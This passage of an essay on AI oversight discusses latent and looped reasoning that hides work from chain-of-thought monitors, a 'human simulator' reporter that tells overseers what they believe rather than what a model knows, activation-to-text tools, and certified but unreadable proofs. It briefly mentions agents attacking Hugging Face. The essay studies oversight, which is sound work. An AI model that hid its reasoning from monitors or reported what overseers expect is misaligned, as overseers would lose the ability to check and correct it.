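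|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Answers only | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Coconut's stages without latent states | 21.6% | 95.5% |

Coconut did worse than written reasoning at arithmetic, though it generated about a third as many tokens (words, word fragments and latent states). It did much better on the puzzles, but the last row suggests that the latent states were not the main reason. A model that went through the same stages, losing its written steps without gaining latent states, did almost as well. The latent states did help with arithmetic, where accuracy was more than 12 points lower without them.

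Hao and colleagues examined the states by switching the model back to words partway through and recording the probabilities it gave to possible next words. One puzzle had four possible first steps, each with an invented name. After one latent state, the model gave the highest probability, 0.33, to "lempus". After two, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which follows from a different first step, "grimpus". The first state apparently held several options at once, whereas a written step would have named only one.

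Such readings can mislead. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) warns that a reader may be able to decode a latent state that has no effect on the answer, because the model can use a shortcut from the question to the answer or settle on an answer before the latent steps begin. For example, the number 36 might be present in a state that the model never uses.

### Looped models

CODI, a 2025 successor to Coconut, ties the latent states more closely to written reasoning. According to *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), it trains a model to produce the right answer and to match, at certain steps, the internal states of a model that writes out its reasoning.

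Looped models instead run the same layers several times before producing an output, which adds depth without adding layers. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) describes how later rounds of a long loop can overwrite correct intermediate deductions and even undo a finished solution. Its remedy, InfiLoop, learns which earlier results to keep. An InfiLoop model with only 7 million parameters solved 97.9% of a set of very hard sudokus and kept improving beyond 20,000 steps. An overseer can check a completed sudoku in a minute without following those steps, but most work doesn't produce a result that can be checked so easily.

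Looping reached a leading commercial model in September 2026. Kahn (2026) reports in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* that part of GPT-6 Astra uses it, which can save a lot of computation. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied to critics that the company cares deeply about monitoring chains of thought, and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. Several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

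OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), in a passage quoted by *Astra is hard to monitor*, acknowledges that Astra's chain of thought contains less evidence of misbehaviour than earlier models' did. It is uncertain whether looping is the cause. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka offers the alternative explanation that a more capable model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it needs to write out less reasoning. His article appears in Chinese translation as 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*. The translation also cites Pachocki's statement that the depth of current leading models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. According to 凤凰网, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon is also less monitorable than its predecessors.

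Raschka's explanation plausibly accounts for the shorter text, and twice GPT-4's depth is far below 20,000 steps. But OpenAI's study found that some architectural changes help models reason without writing, so looping may have contributed. Outsiders can't separate the causes without the company's data. Redwood Research (2026), an AI safety organisation, proposes that companies regularly publish externally verified information on how much latent reasoning their architectures allow.

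### Two reporters with the same score

If the reasoning stays in a model's internal states, an overseer might train a second AI system to report what those states contain. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu call this second system a *reporter* and describe the main difficulty with it in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). People can judge the reporter's answers only by what they themselves believe, so it may learn to report what a person would believe instead of what the model knows. Here, a model "knows" something if its internal states carry the information and its predictions depend on it.

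Suppose the water company's model forecasts the flow below a dam. It takes in rainfall, water pressure and a reservoir gauge reading, and its internal states include an accurate estimate of the water level. The engineers see only the gauge. They train a reporter to answer, from the model's states, whether the reservoir holds more than 50,000 megalitres. Two different rules could produce the reporter's answers.

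- The *direct translator* looks up the model's own estimate of the level and compares it with 50,000.
- The *human simulator* works out what an engineer who had seen the gauge would answer.

| Day | True level (megalitres) | Gauge | Engineers' answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In training | 72,000 | 72,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| In training | 43,000 | 43,000 | No | No | No |
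| Later, gauge jammed | 44,000 | 61,000 | Yes | No | Yes |

If the gauge worked on all 1,000 training days, both rules score 1,000 out of 1,000, so the company can't use the score to choose between them. They differ only on the day the gauge jams, which is when the company most needs the reporter. If the company has trained a human simulator, the report will agree with the broken gauge and make the engineers more confident in a false belief.

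Training can also favour the wrong rule. If the gauge had jammed on ten of the training days and misled the engineers each time, the direct translator would score 990, while the human simulator would still score 1,000. The company could send divers to measure the level and correct those ten answers. Both rules would then score 1,000 again, provided the simulator now imitates an engineer who has read the divers' report. The two rules would still give different answers on a day when the divers were wrong too.

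Christiano and his colleagues considered many remedies, such as better-informed judges and penalties for complicated reporters, and for each one described a case in which training could still produce a human simulator. They wanted a method that works in the worst case, so these cases don't show that training usually goes wrong. If a model stores the water level as a single number, looking it up is probably simpler than imitating an engineer. The problem is more serious for concepts that people lack, because the reporter has no ready-made number to match with the question. To learn what a state representing such a concept means, an overseer has to rely on the reporter's answer, whereas Dyson could ask Feynman what a diagram meant.

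### Turning internal states into text

Several recent systems turn a model's internal states, or *activations*, into ordinary language, and *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) surveys them. Activation Oracles take an activation as input and answer any question about it in words. They learn to do this from training questions, so the dispute between the two reporters applies to them wherever the trainers' answers could be wrong.

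Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026, don't need a person to mark the descriptions. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) trained some on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. After a warm start on supervised examples, the training repeats these steps:

1. Record the activation at one word in one layer of the model, here layer 24.
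2. Have a language model called the *verbalizer* write a description of it.
3. Give only the description to a second model, the *reconstructor*, which tries to reproduce the original numbers.
4. Reward the verbalizer for a small squared error, and train the reconstructor to make the error smaller still.

Researchers often report the result as *explained variance*. If always guessing the average activation gives a mean squared error of 200, and the reconstructor's error is 50, the descriptions explain 75% of the variance. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that NLAs lose little explained variance when applied to lightly retrained versions of the same model. An overseer may therefore be able to keep using the same NLA after a minor update to the model.

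A good reconstruction shows that the description carries information about the activation, but not that its words mean what a reader takes them to mean. Translating the description back can't expose a mistake that both directions share, such as using "rising" to mean "falling". The warm start makes such a crude reversal unlikely, and a penalty during training discourages descriptions that only the reconstructor could understand, but neither guarantees that every word keeps its ordinary meaning.

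In an early test by Chalnev, which the survey recounts, descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the cycle of description and reconstruction worked, not that the descriptions were good. A description can identify an activation without reporting what it contains. Linear probes, simple formulas fitted to the activations, classified the same activations more accurately than the system that wrote the descriptions.

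Prediction is a more demanding test, because it compares the text with a fact that played no part in the reconstruction. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* uses English essays by people with one of nine native languages. Qwen3-8B has to name the writer's native language, once from the essay and once from descriptions of four to eight activations recorded while it processed the essay. The researchers word the question in 32 ways, in case one wording fails. If the descriptions lead to better answers than the essay does, they reveal information that the model did not state when asked. The researchers can score the answers because they know each writer's native language, but an overseer has no known answers to check against for a model's plans, or for a concept that only the model uses.

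Researchers can also change an activation and observe what else changes. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) uses a simple version of this to test a different kind of readout, which ranks candidate phrases by how well they fit an activation. It keeps the candidates fixed and swaps in an activation from another text. If the ranking stayed the same, the readout would be responding to the candidates and not to the model's state. To find out whether the model uses what a description mentions, researchers have to change the activation inside the model and check whether the answer changes as the description predicts.

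Even then, more than one interpretation may fit. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) considers an activation described as a model's belief that it is being tested. The activation might instead represent that the prompt looks artificial, or that it is formatted like a benchmark. These features usually occur together, so the activation would respond in the same way to the same manipulations whichever it represents. To distinguish between them, an overseer needs cases where they don't occur together, such as an oddly formatted request from a real customer or a test that reads like a normal conversation, and she can construct such cases only for the alternatives she has thought of.

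NLAs avoid one cause of the human-simulator problem, because their reward does not depend on what people believe. But different reporters can still earn the same reward, so for now their descriptions are more useful as leads for an investigation than as grounds for approving a result. If a description mentions a jammed gauge, for example, the engineers have a good reason to inspect the gauge, which they can do without trusting the description.

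### What readable reasoning costs

Because there is no reliable way to translate a model's internal states, there is a strong case for keeping its reasoning in readable text. People can read text without a second AI system to decode it, and they can dispute individual steps. Investigators can also return to it after an incident. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

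The argument that readable reasoning will disappear is based on its inefficiency. Writing takes computing time, and a single word can carry only a little of the information in a model's internal state. If a company can get the same results with less computing by moving some of the work into latent states, its competitors will be under pressure to follow. Guan, Wang and colleagues found in *Monitoring Monitorability* that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one's ability and be easier to monitor, but it uses more computing overall. As with the models that OpenAI trained to write checkable arithmetic, developers have to accept a drawback in exchange for legibility.

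An agreement to avoid latent architectures would solve only part of the problem. If better prediction by itself lets models do more without writing, reasoning will become less visible even in conventional models. Pachocki also expects monitoring to become harder for reasons that don't depend on architecture. Experts interviewed for *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), an AISI report from May, disagreed about latent reasoning, and later evidence does not show how far companies will take it. Coconut lost accuracy at arithmetic, and InfiLoop's best results are on puzzles.

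Further training may restore some of the monitorability that a model's reasoning has lost. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output, without using human labels or a monitor. It improved monitorability in all three models tested, whose reasoning had become less monitorable, in one case because training had compressed it. A private shorthand could also earn this reward, so an overseer would still have to test whether people can read the resulting reasoning.

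AISI found no sign that the decline will reverse by itself, but considers monitoring still useful, especially for misbehaviour that requires long reasoning. An overseer who relies on chains of thought should therefore measure, for each new model, how difficult a task it can complete without writing out its reasoning, using the kinds of task she oversees. The model's reasoning on easier tasks may never appear in the text she reads.

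## Learning the ideas behind a result known to be correct

An overseer can be sure that a result is correct without knowing any of the ideas behind it. Mathematicians have been in this position since 21 November 2026, when the Lean and Mathlib communities certified Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. On the day the proof was released, Konstantin Kakaes wrote in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that if the code passed its checks, mathematicians would probably accept the proof before anyone fully understood it.

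A proof that people can read is not necessarily more likely to be correct. At about the same time, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo wrote without AI. Torres notes that readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within hours.

### Explaining the Riemann proof

The prose draft is about 60,000 pages long. Alpöge had given a figure of more than 250,000 but later admitted that it was a joke, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Reading the draft at 20 pages every working day would take about twelve years. The reader would also need to know many subjects. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio wrote that the argument "basically contains all number theory produced in the last 50 years".

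The rewritten proof of 25 November has two editions, the compact one of 76,000 lines and a readable one that, according to Rubinstein, has about 300,000. Making the proof easier to follow made it about four times as long.

Other people have mapped the argument. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated atlas, divides it into 14 components that form three main steps:

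1. **Arithmetic.** Certain weighted sums over the primes up to x, measured against their expected values, stay below roughly √x throughout some very late stretches of the number line.
2. **Analysis.** If the zeta function had a zero with real part 0.7, such a sum would rise to roughly x^0.7 somewhere in those stretches. For x = 10²⁰, that is 10¹⁴, or ten thousand times √x, which contradicts step 1. The same reasoning excludes every real part above 1/2.
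3. **Symmetry.** Apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, the zeros come in pairs, s and 1 − s. A zero with real part 0.3 would have a partner with real part 0.7, so it can't exist either. Only 1/2 is left.

Number theorists know the methods of steps 2 and 3 well. The difficulty is in step 1, which uses chains of about √x constructions called theta lifts and tools from several other advanced subjects. Lean has also checked the later steps separately, with the bound from step 1 as an explicit assumption, so a reader can study those steps first and know exactly what bound step 1 has to prove.

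Rubinstein published a 164-page guide to the proof the day after its release and a 265-page version the day after that, written with the help of three AI systems. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, then reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses stated in classical terms, none of which it proves outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation that draws on Rubinstein's guide and the shortened Lean proof, but it also leaves an arithmetic bound underived. As of early December, both accounts explained how the Riemann hypothesis follows from the arithmetic but left some of the arithmetic unexplained.

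The Lean code proves the theorem, so the guide's thirteen unproved hypotheses are gaps only in the explanation, whereas in an ordinary manuscript they would mean there was no proof. But the certification covers only the code, so a mistake in translating it into classical terms could have made one of the hypotheses false.

Maps of the code have similar limits. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap* draws every file as a rectangle and colours it by the field of mathematics that a classifier predicts. The classifier agrees with a language model's reading of the file only about half the time. The page also marks where each step of the argument seems to be, following a blueprint that it describes as "one reader's interpretation". A number theorist can use such a map to decide where to start reading, but she still has to read the code to find out why a step works.

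Hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Jack Thorne speak about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Alpöge expected the argument to become much simpler almost immediately, while the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought distilling its ideas would take years. Both may be right, since the code shrank within five days but the arithmetic still lacks a full explanation.

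### From a certified proof to shared mathematics

In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) explain why a formal proof may be of little use to mathematicians. When nobody seriously doubts a theorem, they argue, the value of formalizing it lies in what people can do with the result, such as generalizing it, connecting it with another subject or finding better definitions.

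Avigad and colleagues give the example of Maryna Viazovska's solution of the sphere-packing problem in eight dimensions. A team was already formalizing it when the company Math Inc. produced a proof with AI. The team found that cleaning up the AI's code was more trouble than it was worth, so it threw the code away and wrote its own, still with a lot of help from AI. Avigad and colleagues also expect Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to have little lasting value as code.

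They judge OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluids, differently. The written proof was mostly incomprehensible, so the formal proof in Lean did much more to persuade people that the solution was correct. But they think even the formal proof had drawbacks, partly because a focus on correctness may discourage people from trying to understand the problem.

Avigad and colleagues say that a bad formalization of known results is worse than none, because it could waste money and discourage better work. This is a reasonable concern for people building a library, but it matters much less to an overseer who only needs to know whether one theorem is true.

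Anthropic's work on the zeros of the zeta function has been praised because other mathematicians built on it. In August 2026 Alpöge and Furman showed that more than two-thirds of the zeros lie on the line with real part 1/2 and are simple, which means that the function's rate of change is not zero there. *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) cites a new proof by Lamzouri from September and a paper by Knausgård from October that raises the proportion to 67.35%. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis later showed that all of these zeros lie on the line, but it does not show whether they are simple, so the earlier ideas may still be useful.

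In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal argued in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of mathematics, which is understanding. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. A week later, Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposed giving academic credit for new "motivated explanations", much as mathematicians have given it for new proofs. Mathematicians usually call a step motivated if a reader can see why someone would think of trying it.

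An example from Venkatesh shows what motivation adds. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved a competition problem, which was to find all positive whole numbers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a is the same for every large enough n. The only solution is a = b = 1. AlphaProof's key idea was to look at remainders on division by ab + 1.

For a = 2 and b = 3, ab + 1 is 7. When n = 5, the numbers 2ⁿ + 3 and 3ⁿ + 2 are 35 and 245, both multiples of 7. When n = 6, they are 67 and 731, and neither is a multiple of 7. Their remainders on division by 7 repeat every time n increases by 6, so their greatest common divisor never becomes constant. A similar argument works for every pair except a = b = 1.

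Anyone can check this proof, but AlphaProof gave no reason for choosing ab + 1. Venkatesh's own solution works one prime at a time, as number theorists usually do, which reveals that the important primes are those that divide ab + 1. Dividing by ab + 1 handles all of them at once. A student who sees his solution learns to work one prime at a time, which also works on other problems.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that the Riemann proof is not really a proof, because a proof has to be shareable and intelligible and has to give people insight. One can define the word that way, but doing so does not make the hypothesis any less certain. By that definition, Heegner's 1952 argument would arguably not have counted as a proof until specialists learned to read it fifteen years later, although he had not changed a line. De Toffoli and Duede are more convincing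 when they describe what mathematicians still lack.

### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The Riemann hypothesis concerns objects that mathematicians already knew, but in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for chess ideas that people might not have. They studied AlphaZero, a program that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations and became stronger than any human player by playing against itself.

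To find a concept, the researchers took these steps:

1. They chose positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move.
2. They recorded the network's internal states along the continuation that AlphaZero preferred and along worse ones that it had considered.
3. They looked for a set of weights, as many of them zero as possible, that consistently gave the preferred continuation a higher score. The score is the sum of the numbers in a state, each multiplied by its weight. If the plan was to prevent something, they looked for a lower score.

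Suppose an internal state had only three numbers, and was (4, 7, 2) on the preferred continuation and (6, 3, 2) on a worse one. The weights (0, 1, 0) give scores of 7 and 3, so the middle number may represent what made the plan attractive. A set of weights like this is a direction in the space of internal states. In the layer the researchers mainly used, each state has 16,384 numbers.

A direction may reflect only a quirk of one position, so the researchers applied two filters. One tested whether a concept was *teachable*. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the final version's move in the relevant positions, trained it on examples of the concept, and tested it on new examples. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

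To test for novelty, they took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from strong human players' games, and recorded the network's states for both. They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct its direction more accurately than patterns from the human games. That removed another 27.1%, so about 17 of 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

A direction that passes the novelty filter fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, but people may already know the idea behind it. One of the concepts included provoking an opponent's pawn with a bishop, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that human players do this too.

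They also tested whether AlphaZero uses such directions. When they pushed the network's state along the direction for a concept that people had already labelled, AlphaZero solved more puzzles about that concept.

Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, four of the world's best chess players, then tried to learn the new concepts. Each first attempted four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those puzzles, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description for any concept. The study reports scores as percentages and doesn't match them to named players. The number of puzzles can be worked out from those percentages.

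| Grandmaster | Puzzles per test | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0 (0%) | 5 (42%) |
| 2 | 12 | 4 (33%) | 7 (58%) |
| 3 | 12 | 3 (25%) | 5 (42%) |
| 4 | 16 | 6 (38%) | 7 (44%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, to tempt Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the defences around Black's king, which made a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster, who called the idea "clever", had solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before seeing AlphaZero's calculations, and solved two of the four new ones afterwards. With another concept, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before seeing its calculations, but missed AlphaZero's move in a new puzzle afterwards.

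All four players improved, but together they solved only 11 more puzzles, going from 13 of 52 to 24. The puzzles in the final test may have been easier, and there was no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's calculations. This is encouraging evidence that experts can learn a machine's concepts from examples, but there is too little of it to show how reliably they can do so.

"Correct" also means that the player chose AlphaZero's move. This is a good standard in chess because AlphaZero plays better than any person. But an overseer needs to recognise when a system is wrong, and people who had only learned to imitate the system would score well on this test even when it was mistaken. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves and see how AlphaZero replies, which would help them understand why it rejects an alternative, much as Dyson learned Feynman's method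 by talking with him.

### New words for a machine's concepts

The grandmasters had no name for what they learned, which makes it hard to discuss with anyone else. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose coining words for concepts that people have and machines lack, or the reverse. They argue that new words would help even though existing words might be able to describe any concept at length. Without the word "house", people would have to repeat the description every time and couldn't form words such as "houseboat".

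Using an old word for a machine's concept can mislead people. OpenAI researchers found a single value in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and named it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would call the concept `sentiment_M`, with M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from what people mean by sentiment. Huntington similarly circled his plus signs to distinguish them from ordinary addition.

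The researchers also added new words to a language model. They gave each word its own list of numbers, like those the model uses for ordinary words, and trained only that list, using examples of which answers people would prefer. The rest of the model didn't change, so it handles prompts without the new words exactly as before. Putting `length_H` (H for human) in a prompt controlled the length of the answers, and `diverse_H` made them more varied. A third word, `good_M`, stood for the model's own idea of a good answer, and people could use it to see what kinds of answer the model rates highly.

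Length was an easy first concept because people already understand it and can check whether the model does by counting words. The word `good_M` is closer to an overseer's problem. Hewitt and colleagues point out that someone can refer to a concept without understanding it. One could test whether people have learned what `good_M` means by showing them examples and then asking them to predict which of two new answers the model would prefer.

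Some people expect the problem to disappear as larger models come to share human concepts. Hewitt and colleagues expect the opposite once models surpass people, and nobody can yet settle the question. In the meantime, inventing a word takes little effort. The engineer working with the power-cut program's *q* would be wise not to call it "risk" until she knows it behaves like risk.

### When certification is enough

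Many people who use a result need only its statement. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld proved that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, a standard formula for the number of primes up to x is off by less than √x × ln(x)/(8π) for every x ≥ 2,657. Anyone can now rely on that bound without knowing what a theta lift is. For x = 10⁴⁰, the formula gives about 1.1 × 10³⁸ primes, with an error of less than 3.7 × 10²⁰, or about one part in 300 quadrillion.

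Mathematicians are already using certified results in this way. *Sharp tails for arguments of Dirichlet $L$-functions* (2026) cites theorems in Alpöge's code by name, along with Sutherland's verification files. *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) lists work that builds on OpenAI's October release. For example, Murphy used a formalized result about the zeta function in Lean proofs about class numbers, the subject of Heegner's paper.

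Extending a result usually requires knowing more than its statement. According to the same list, Sela Navot and Jeroen Zuiddam independently extended one of OpenAI's bounds on the arithmetic needed to multiply matrices from complex numbers to every number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. The original statement does not cover those other systems, so they had to adapt the proof. Similarly, Alpöge's theorems do not cover the Dedekind zeta functions, which belong to larger number systems. Nobody can learn from the certificate whether his method would work for those functions.

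An overseer also needs some understanding of a result to notice that she has asked for the wrong thing. Suppose the hospital receives a certified proof that its program never double-books a theatre, even allowing for cleaning. A program that refused every booking would satisfy that statement, but the staff would notice on the first day. They might take months to notice if it refused only long afternoon operations, which would also satisfy the statement. An engineer who knew how the program avoids clashes could see the problem before the hospital installed it.

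Overseers can also check for side effects without learning every idea behind a result. Suppose the water company has a proof that its plan would have kept the reservoir above the minimum level in every drought on record. The proven statement doesn't cover the river below the dam. If the engineers learn that the plan works by holding back water each spring, they can ask a biologist how that would affect spawning fish. They don't need to know how the AI system found the plan or why it beats the alternatives. A few pages on when the plan releases water might be enough, even if the proof ran to millions of lines.
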